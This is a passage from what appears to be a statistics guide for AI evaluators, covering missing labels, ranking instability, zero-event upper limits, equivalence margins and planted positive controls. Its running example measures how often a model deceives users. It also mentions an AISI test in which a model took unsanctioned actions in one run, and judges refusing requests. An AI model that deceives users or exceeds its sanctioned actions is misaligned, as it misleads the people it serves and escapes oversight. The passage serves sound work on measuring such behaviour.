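where the second term is zero for a case without a label. The predictions fill in what is missing, and the scaled differences correct the predictions. A long transcript with a 40% chance of getting a label has its difference multiplied by 2.5, because it stands for similar transcripts whose prediction errors nobody can see.

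The split by length shows why one correct model is enough. Here we ignore the separate data in the first step and assume that the correct models reproduce the table, with predicted rates of 5% for short transcripts and 35% for long ones, and labelling probabilities of 80% and 40%. A wrong prediction model puts the rate for long transcripts at 25%, and a wrong labelling model gives every transcript a labelling probability of 60%.

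| Prediction model | Labelling model | Predictions alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Right | Wrong | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Wrong | Right | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15% | 15% | 18.3% |

In the third row, the predictions add up to only 30 positives. The wrong model predicts 10 positives among the 40 labelled long transcripts, but there are 14. Dividing the difference of four by 0.4 gives 10, which brings the total back to 40, or 20% of 200. In the second row, the predictions are right on average, so the differences cancel and it doesn't matter what the evaluators divide them by.

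The method still assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded features. It also requires every case to have some chance of getting a label, because otherwise no labelled case could represent it. If that chance is only 1%, the case's difference is multiplied by 100, so a single unusual label can dominate the result. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this instability and suggest other weights that may be more stable.

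In one set of their simulations, with 10,000 cases and a true average of 5, the typical error was about 0.24 when at least one model was right. When both were wrong, it was about 1.6, slightly worse than the 1.4 from using the wrong predictions alone. Adding a second wrong model may therefore increase the error, so the correction in the last row of the table above shouldn't be taken as typical.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset, which has 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversations. People had rated the messages for qualities such as humour and toxicity. The researchers hid some of these ratings, with a probability that depended on the content of the message, and tried to recover the true averages. Averages over only the visible ratings were biased, and their confidence intervals did not contain the true values. The doubly robust estimates were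 closer to the true averages.

Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated messages. When Zeng and colleagues ignored this, the interval for humour was too narrow and missed the true average. An interval that allowed for it included the true average. In a second test, they chose which ratings to hide based on the whole conversation up to that point. The adjusted estimates were closer to the true averages for three of the four measures (quality, humour and toxicity), but not for creativity.

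The researchers did the hiding themselves, so they knew that recorded features explained it. The test is good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, but it can't show whether real annotators skip messages for reasons that the features capture. An annotator who skips a message because it is upsetting may be responding to something the recorded features describe badly.

### Comparing two models on different cases

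Dropped cases can reverse a comparison even when each percentage is correct. Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions.

| Model | Valid answers | Right | Share of valid answers | Share of all questions | Worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 90% | 45% | 45% to 95% |
| B | 190 | 150 | 79% | 75% | 75% to 80% |

A leads on valid answers and B leads on all questions. If the target quantity is right answers per request, B is the better model, and the invalid answers add no uncertainty. The limits apply when evaluators want to know how many questions each model would get right if all its answers were valid. The two models' limits overlap, so the counts don't show which model would do better. To match B, A would need to be right on between 60% and 70% of the questions where its answers were invalid, depending on how many of B's ten invalid answers would have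 been right. That is plausible if A misses the answer format at random, but much less so if it breaks down on hard questions.

Comparing the models only on questions that both answered validly removes the difference in difficulty. Here, at least 90 questions qualify. Suppose 95 do, and A is right on 86 of them (91%) and B on 88 (93%). B's lower score on valid answers then comes from the other 95 questions it answered, where it was right on only 62. A gave no valid answer to those questions, which were evidently harder. Readers can't work this out from the published totals, so evaluators need to release the result for each question. The comparison also applies only to the questions that every model answered, which are often the easy ones.

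In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words, and measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same. They counted a reply that the scoring program couldn't read as a disagreement, because the judge did finish a reply. If the provider reported a refusal, they dropped the pair from the denominator. Treating refusal as a verdict would give a judge that refused everything a perfect consistency score.

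In one task, models judge which of two passages is more relevant to a medical topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verdict in 583 of 1,000 calls, refused in 249 and gave an unreadable reply in 168. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% of the same requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the three judges' scores covered different items. Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three judges had answered under both wordings. No score moved by more than 0.008, so the difference in items doesn't explain why the judges scored differently.

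Bellibatlu and colleagues report a comparison on common items and a count that treats every refusal as a disagreement. The second count matters because rewording a request can change whether the judge answers at all. If Sonnet answers under one wording and refuses under the other, that is an effect of the wording, but a comparison restricted to answered items leaves it out. Sonnet's worst-case limits on this task run from 0.486 to 0.746. The range is 0.26 wide because 130 of the 500 pairs have no known result. The researchers prefer this wide range to a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can check.

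### Two votes in 57,000

A tiny dropped share can't move a rate far, but it can still change a ranking, because first place can depend on any margin, however small. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

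probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculate the scores, because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long. MIT News reports in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that removing two of more than 57,000 votes, or 0.0035%, changed which model came first. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes, about 3%.

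Recalculating the scores after removing the votes confirms that every reported reversal is real. But the search can miss reversals, so a ranking may be unstable even if the search finds none.

The two votes were the most damaging the method could find, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Still, the result shows that the top two models were practically tied and that their order was weak evidence of which was better. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that many influential votes looked like mistakes, with the user choosing the clearly worse answer. An evaluator who filtered out careless votes could therefore change the winner without meaning to. Publishing such models as tied would make the results depend less on that filtering decision.

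### Tasks that developers kept back

The evaluators in all of these examples know how many cases they lost, but in METR's research on programmers, some cases never entered the records. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

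METR (2026) published the results in February and advised against relying on them. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, partly because they didn't want to work without AI and probably also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. AI likely saves the most time for the missing tasks and people, so METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the true effect. It also calls the data very weak evidence for how much larger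 the effect is.

The identity from the start also applies to an average saving. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 60% on those they withhold. If they withhold a fifth of their tasks, the average saving per task is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 60, or about 15%. If they withhold 5%, it is about 7%. These figures are invented, and METR can't get real ones from this experiment because nobody counted the withheld tasks. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and a developer who withheld one counts the same as one who withheld twenty.

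Withholding a task before random assignment changes which tasks the result applies to, but the comparison stays fair for the remaining tasks because those done with and without AI come from the same list. Abandoning a task after assignment is more damaging because it can bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI look quicker than they should, and the measured benefit of AI is too small even for the tasks that developers submitted.

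METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does a fixed set of tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but might be less like their ordinary work. METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. Developers would then have less incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects this to worsen selection bias among developers, because anyone unwilling to give up AI for that long would have a stronger reason to stay out.

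## Stating a null result as a limit on the hypothesis

Suppose the readers in the running example had found no deception in any of the 120 transcripts with a usable label. They could truthfully report that they found no evidence of deception, but so could evaluators who had read only five transcripts. That statement leaves out how much deception the evaluation could have missed. A complete report of a null result also gives an upper limit, the largest rate or effect still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

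The medical statisticians Altman and Bland made this argument in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when the difference between its treatments was not statistically significant, which by convention means a P value above 5%. With such a P value, if the treatments were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed more than one time in 20. Such a trial has failed to find a difference but has not shown that there is none, and a small trial can easily miss a large effect.

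*Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) describes a trial in which the surgeons concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective against repeated middle-ear infections, even though their 95% interval was compatible with an absolute reduction of 18% in further episodes. The surgeons had been looking for a reduction of 25%, but patients might well want one of 18%.

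*Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes two possible readings of a null result. Either the trial provides no evidence about whether the treatment works, or it provides evidence that the treatment doesn't work. A significance test can't show which reading is right, and researchers who choose the wrong one may abandon a useful treatment or keep testing a useless one. The mistake is still common. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a study of viruses in wild salmon in which researchers rejected three hypotheses about the harm caused by infection because their results were not significant.

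Physicists who search for something and don't find it publish the values that their data exclude. *Search for dark matter annihilation in the Sun* (2026) uses 15 years of data from ANTARES, a neutrino telescope. If dark-matter particles collect in the Sun and destroy one another, they should produce extra neutrinos from that direction. The researchers found no significant excess and published upper limits on how readily dark-matter particles collide with protons and neutrons, rather than concluding that dark matter doesn't exist.

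These limits depend on the hypothesis, with a separate value for each particle mass from 35 GeV to 10 TeV (a proton is about 1 GeV), for each of three ways the particles might annihilate, and for two kinds of collision. The results are evidence against a theory only if it predicts more frequent collisions than the limit for its particle. The new limits are two to three times tighter than those from the telescope's first years of data, so the longer search produced a stronger result even though neither search found anything.

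### The upper limit for zero events

The equivalent calculation for an evaluation takes two lines. If the true rate is *p*, a single case is clean with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

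| Usable cases, no events | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In the running example, 120 usable transcripts give a limit of 2.5%. Using all 400 would give 0.75%, a limit more than three times as strict, but nobody labelled 280 of those transcripts. Even the 2.5% limit depends on the assumptions that the readers would have recognised any deception in the transcripts they read and that the 80 inspected transcripts without a label resemble the labelled ones.

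The limit applies to any runs the model could produce under the same conditions, not only to those already collected. If the readers had labelled all 400 transcripts and found no cases, the rate in that set would be zero, but the limit for further runs would still be 0.75%.

In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for auditing a program that detects AI-written text. An auditor must test at least 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show that the program wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. A 95% limit of 2.5% on a model's rate of deception means that a model with a higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate is below 2.5% with 95% probability, and Mandap and colleagues caution that the limit is not a probability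 statement about the true rate. Errors can still follow a clean audit, so a rate just under 2.5% would mean almost 250 deceptive runs in every 10,000.

The auditor also has to fix the number of runs in advance. A model that deceives users in 3% of runs will show no deception in a batch of 120 about 2.6% of the time. An auditor who ran up to ten such batches and published the first one without deception would have a 23% chance of reporting a limit of 2.5%, which is below the true rate.

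The formula also helps with comparisons. In AISI's test with open internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in 44 runs combined. These results don't establish a difference, because no events in 44 runs gives an upper limit of 6.6%, which is above Sol's observed 3%. The five models averaged about nine runs each, and no events in nine runs gives a limit of 28%.

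### Cases that are not independent

The formula multiplies the chances of a clean result in each case, which is valid only if the cases are independent. Repeated runs of one task usually aren't. If a task gives an agent no reason to deceive anyone, the tenth run adds little to what the first nine showed. Mandap and colleagues' examples of dependent cases are documents that share an author and texts generated from related prompts.

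Suppose an evaluation runs each of 40 tasks ten times, and people label all 400 runs and find no deception. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the deception rate is 0.75%. If all ten runs of a task always turn out the same way, the evaluators have only 40 independent cases, and the limit is 7.2%.

The truth is usually somewhere between these. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, in which *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task:

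effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 400 runs count as about 211 independent runs, and the limit is 1.4%. This correction is only a rough guide for rare events. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from task to task and gives about 1.1% here. Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a test with no events, because every task has the same result. They have to take it from an earlier evaluation or publish the limit for several plausible values of the correlation.

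Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, show how much the choice of unit can matter. They test a method that looks for faults in a simulated decision-making system by comparing summaries of its behaviour. The system has 24 components and runs at three levels of demand, giving 72 combinations. Its own decisions determine which situations arise (a closed loop), so a component it rarely uses produces little data to inspect. There was enough data for 54 of the combinations, covering 20 of the components.

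Zhu and Chang then ran the method without planting a fault to see whether it would still report one, and it did not. Counting components gives 0 of 20 and an upper limit of 13.9%, while counting combinations gives 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. They base their claim on the 20 components, the more cautious choice, because one component probably behaves similarly at different levels of demand. They also state that a simulated episode is not an independent unit. Dividing three by the 3,456,000 episodes in their main test schedule would give a limit below one in a million.

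Zhu and Chang set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so 13.9% passes. Neither limit would have met a tolerance of 5%, and they say they are not guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate.

Their results also show why evaluators should specify whether a limit is one-sided or two-sided. For a different check that also had no events in 20 components, they report an interval from 0% to 16.8%. That interval is two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail, while the 13.9% limit is one-sided, with the full 5% in the upper tail.

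Kaur found a related problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were judged this harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment.

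### What a clean red-team test is worth

Red-teamers attack a model to see whether they can make it behave harmfully. Kaur, of the security firm APIsec, asks how much a reader should learn when such a test finds nothing. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The next table gives the chance that a model produces no harmful replies on this test, and the number of prompts needed to bring that chance below 5%.

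| True harm rate | Chance of passing with 520 prompts | Prompts for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. It is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because such a model would pass more often than not.

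Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by comparing two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. After 520 clean replies, someone who initially thought rates of 1% and 0.5% were equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of only 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to 44%, so the reader learns very little from the same published result ("no harmful replies to 520 prompts").

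The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, this regulator needs 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, but 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%. For rare and catastrophic harms, testing more prompts soon becomes impractical, so a developer needs some other kind of evidence.

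Kaur also argues that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and that at a rate of 1% it carries 1.4 times as much information. This is correct but easy to misread. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520, so both results suggest that the true rate is lower. For a test of this size, a clean result outweighs a failure that suggests a higher rate only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, a single failure is stronger evidence.

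Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer attempts. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to cut the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, however, five failed campaigns would together be weaker evidence than one failure in the original example. A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply.

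This conclusion may suit a security firm, but anyone can check the arithmetic, most of which was standard long before language models. The choice of harm rates is weaker. Kaur acknowledges that the rates are assumptions and that there are few published estimates for leading models.

The 0.57% limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. When Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The designers meant the test prompts to resemble those of real attackers, and a comparison with ordinary use doesn't show whether they do. Without an argument connecting the test to actual use, a null result places no limit on the harm rate in deployment.

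### Effects too small to matter

Many evaluations compare two rates instead of counting rare events, for example to test whether a model deceives people more often when nobody is watching. Here, a null result is a difference that can't be distinguished from zero. Reporting it requires an interval for the difference and a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision.

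An equivalence test determines whether the data exclude every effect at least as large as a chosen margin. Evaluators choose a margin on either side of zero, such as five percentage points, and run two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above −5 points and the other to show that it is below +5. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

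The invented results below all have deception rates of 10% in one group and 11% in the other.

| Runs per group | 90% interval for the difference | Within five points? | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.1 to 8.1 points | No | No |
| 500 | −2.2 to 4.2 points | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 points | Yes | Yes |

With 100 runs per group, the result is inconclusive. With 500, the evaluators can claim that any difference is smaller than five points. With 10,000, they have found a real difference that is too small to matter by their own standard. If they reported only the significance test, the first two results would look the same and the third would look the most worrying.

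Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, because a wide enough margin would make any difference count as equivalence. With a margin of three points, the 500 runs would be inconclusive. In safety tests, evaluators may care only about an increase, in which case an upper margin alone is enough.

Zhu and Chang applied both kinds of margin. They planted faults in their simulated system in two ways and tested whether the planting method mattered once they knew how much of the system's normal activity passed through the faulty part. Adding the planting method improved their predictions by 0.0015 on their measure of accuracy, with a one-sided upper limit of 0.0066. They had decided beforehand that an improvement below 0.01 would be negligible, so this test passed.

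They also estimated how the planting method changed the odds of detecting a fault. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.42 to 1.04, where 1 means no difference. By a conventional test, this result would be "not significant" because the interval includes 1. But their range for practical equivalence was 0.5 to 2.0, and the interval extends below it, so they don't claim that the two planting methods are equivalent on this measure. (The 90% interval would probably extend below 0.5 as well.) They are cautious even about the test that passed, because its limit was fairly close to the margin and their way of calculating intervals may make them too narrow with only 20 components.

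### A trial of laboratory skills

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without language models. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

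The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Twenty-five participants who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures.

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to report the result as "language models don't help". If the true success rate without language models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 20%.

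Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included using a pipette and measuring RNA. They estimate that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and conclude that the trial likely rules out effects greater than 2.62-fold. The upper end matches that of the previous interval by coincidence. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it depends on a statistical model of how the tasks relate, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

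Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks. The combined analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the effect on a typical task is positive.

Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Whether that is justified depends on the smallest effect of interest. The trial is fairly reassuring if only a threefold increase would be alarming, but less so if a doubling would be, because the trial doesn't exclude one.

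The limit is also specific to the models and people tested. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that were available in mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and 81% were undergraduates. The trial sets no limit on how much later models could help, or on what trained biologists, teams or people with more time could do with the same models.

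### Leaving a cell blank

An effect can be missing from a table because it was close to zero or because nobody could measure it. Du and Hu (2026) had to distinguish these two cases in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, which studies why language models answer questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In one experiment, they alter a model's activations and measure how often it answers questions it previously declined. The denominator is the number of questions the unaltered model declined.

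At baseline, the four models Du and Hu tested declined 0, 1, 4 and 2 questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The first model therefore has no denominator for calculating the intervention's effect. An earlier version of the analysis recorded such results as 0.0, which made a missing baseline look like an intervention without an effect. Du and Hu now report them as not applicable. They also treat results from four or fewer questions as anecdotal. With one eligible question, the measured effect can only be 0% or 100%, and the second model's result changed from one to the other as the intervention became stronger.

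Recording blanks as zeros also inflates the evidence for a null result. When Du and Hu counted only explicit refusals such as "I cannot", 48 of 96 results had no usable baseline. Of the other 48, 47 showed an increase of at most five percentage points. Recording the 48 blanks as zeros would have turned 47 of 48 into 95 of 96, doubling the apparent number of measurements.

An average can also change a great deal depending on whether papers that didn't test a claim are counted as zeros or left out. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score 31 neuroscience papers from −1 to +1 on how far each supports a set of claims. They told the models to give a zero if a paper tested a claim and found neutral results, and a null value if it didn't address the claim. A study that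 records brain waves from the scalp, for instance, can't test a claim about particular layers of the cortex. If three papers support a claim with a score of 1 and the other 28 never tested it, the average is 1 if those 28 are left out and about 0.1 if they are counted as zeros.

Zhu and Chang build the distinction into their procedure. Of the 72 combinations of component and demand, 17 had too little data at the first check and one more failed at the second. The program gives no verdict on these 18 instead of reporting that it detected no fault. Their planned hypotheses can likewise pass, fail or be "not estimable".

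### Model sentences

The sentences below use the running example and the invented tests above, except that "Limit on a benefit" describes the biology trial and "Not measurable" describes Du and Hu's experiment.

| Kind of null result | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| No events, independent cases | "Readers found no deception in the 120 transcripts with a usable label, out of 400 produced. If the unlabelled transcripts are similar, the 95% upper limit on the deception rate is 2.5%." |
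| No events, repeated runs | "We found no deception in ten runs of each of 40 tasks. The 95% upper limit is 0.75% if runs of one task are independent and 7.2% if they always agree." |
| Inconclusive difference | "The difference was 1 point (90% interval −6.1 to 8.1). We cannot exclude a change of 5 points, the smallest that would matter to us." |
| Negligible difference | "The difference was 1 point (90% interval −2.2 to 4.2), within the margin of 5 points that we set before the test." |
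| Limit on a benefit | "For novices using mid-2025 models, the trial likely rules out more than a 2.6-fold increase in success on a typical task. It does not rule out a doubling." |
| Not measurable | "The unaltered model never declined to answer, so we could not measure whether the intervention reduces refusals." |
| Not examined | "Nobody read the other 200 transcripts, and we make no claim about what they contain beyond the estimate from the random sample." |

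Claims about published work need similar care. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a medical review, separates three statements that writers often blur: that a search identified no study, that a particular study did not report a result, and that a measurement is possible but nobody has made it. The first depends on the search and its date, so the review gives the date and notes that a single earlier paper would disprove it. An evaluator could similarly write, "Our search of developers' safety reports, last updated on 1 October, identified no test of this behaviour." The search wouldn't support the much stronger claim that no model has shown the behaviour.

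## Deciding what a null result says about the method

An upper limit describes the model only if the evaluation could have detected the behaviour it tested for. If two readers find no deception in 120 transcripts, the model may rarely deceive anyone, or the readers may be bad at recognising deception. The result alone can't show which is true, a problem philosophers of science identified long before AI evaluations existed.

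### A prediction needs more than the hypothesis

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model deceives users in at least 5% of its runs. That doesn't yet predict what two readers will write down. The prediction also needs assumptions about:

- the prompts, which must give the model as much reason to deceive as its ordinary work does;
- the labels, because readers must recognise deception when they see it;
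- the sample, because the 120 labelled transcripts must resemble the others;
- the instrument, because the software must have recorded everything the model told the user.

The argument then has four steps.

1. If the hypothesis and all four assumptions are true, the chance of finding no deception in 120 transcripts is at most 0.2%.
2. The readers found no deception.
3. Either something very unlikely happened, or at least one of the five statements is false.
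4. Nothing in the result shows which one.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that the prediction came from Newton's whole system, including assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so the error could be anywhere in that system. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, claiming that people could keep any belief "come what may" if they changed enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers often call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, though Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, considers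 the name something of a misnomer because the two claims differ in important ways.

### Whether this protects every hypothesis

If Duhem and Quine are right, it seems nobody ever has to give up a hypothesis. A researcher convinced that a model is deceptive can blame the prompts when readers find nothing, and the inventor of a detection method can blame the labels whenever it fails.

But blaming an assumption is sometimes correct. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed a new planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and the orbit wasn't satisfactorily explained until Einstein's general relativity. In both cases, astronomers could check the new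 assumption separately. An evaluator who blames the labels should likewise be able to say what better labels would show, and then get better labels to check.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected to Quine that a response can be logically possible without being reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this less decisive than it looks, because for Quine the standards of good reasoning are also beliefs that people could revise. Whoever is right, evaluators can agree on their standards before they see the result, which makes it much harder to shift the blame afterwards. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* says scientific honesty requires naming in advance an experiment whose result would make you give up the theory.

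In an evaluation, the plan should name one result that would count against the hypothesis and another that would count against the method. For the 120 transcripts, evaluators could hide 20 deceptive transcripts among them and write:

- If readers find at least 18 of the 20 and no deception in the 120, we reject the hypothesis that the model deceives users in 5% of runs or more.
- If readers find five or fewer of the 20, we conclude that our reading procedure doesn't detect deception of this kind, and we make no claim about the model.
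- If they find between six and 17, we report an adjusted limit and leave the 5% hypothesis open unless the limit excludes it.

A plan like this can't anticipate everything. If the evaluators later discover that the software cut off the end of every transcript, they should withdraw the conclusion, fix the software and repeat the test under the same plan. They can't reasonably find a new fault after every unwelcome result and never run the repaired test.

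### Planted cases and the adjusted limit

Evaluators test whether the method can find the property by inserting cases they know contain it, called planted cases. The procedure for the running example follows.

1. Collect or write 20 transcripts in which the model deceives the user, and have someone outside the reading team confirm each one.
2. Give them the same format and length as the others and shuffle them into the 120, so that readers can't tell which are planted.
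3. Have the readers label all 140 in the usual way.
4. Count how many of the 20 they found. This share estimates the sensitivity.
5. Take the planted transcripts out again. They say nothing about how often the model deceives people, so the denominator is still 120.
6. Divide the upper limit for zero events by the sensitivity.

The last step works because a run produces a finding only if the model deceives the user and the readers notice. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a finding is *p* × sensitivity, and the zero-event formula puts a limit on that product, not on *p*. For 120 transcripts the limit on the product is 2.47%. If the readers found 12 of the 20 planted transcripts, the sensitivity is 0.6, and the limit on the deception rate is

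2.47% ÷ 0.6 = 4.1%

This is a special case of the correction for judge errors. It doesn't need specificity because the readers flagged none of the 120, so there are no false positives to subtract.

The 4.1% figure depends on a sensitivity of exactly 0.6, but that estimate comes from a small sample (12 of 20). The one-sided 95% lower limit on the sensitivity is 39%, and dividing by 0.39 instead of 0.6 gives 6.3%. Even this is slightly optimistic, since either 95% limit could be wrong. Using 97.5% limits for both keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more and gives 8.4%.

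| Planted cases found | Estimated sensitivity | Limit if the estimate is exact | Limit with 97.5% for both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | none | none |

The second row is why the plan above asks for 18. With that many found, even the cautious limit stays below 5%.

In the last row, the readers would have reported no deception whether or not there was any. The null result is therefore not evidence for or against the hypothesis. It does count against the method, but only for the kind of deception that the evaluators planted.

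Experimental scientists call a test of this sort a positive control. PCI Registered Reports is a community of researchers that reviews studies before anyone has collected the data. Its *Guide for Reviewers* asks whether the plan includes such checks, fixed in advance and independent of the main hypothesis. If a crucial check fails, reviewers may in severe cases reject the finished paper. The guide's model example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had found none here, finding none on another planet would have been very weak evidence that it was lifeless.

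### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

The adjusted limit assumes that readers detect natural deception at the same rate as planted deception. Evaluators can plant only what they can think of, and invented lies tend to be clearer than real ones. Real examples from earlier evaluations are more lifelike, but they also tend to be the obvious ones, as with the cheating that people identified by hand for AISI's monitor. Readers who find a planted lie in one of every seven transcripts may also stay more alert than readers who never find one.

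One remedy is to plant several kinds of deception and report the results for each separately. Suppose ten of the planted transcripts contain outright lies and ten contain misleading omissions, and the readers find all ten lies but only two of the omissions. The overall sensitivity is still 12 of 20, or 60%, but it depends on how many of each kind the evaluators planted. If nine out of ten natural deceptions are omissions, the sensitivity is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, and the limit rises from 4.1% to 8.8%. A test that finds no natural cases can't reveal the natural mix, so it is safer to publish a limit for each kind, which here is 2.5% for lies and 12.3% for omissions, before allowing for the small number of planted transcripts.

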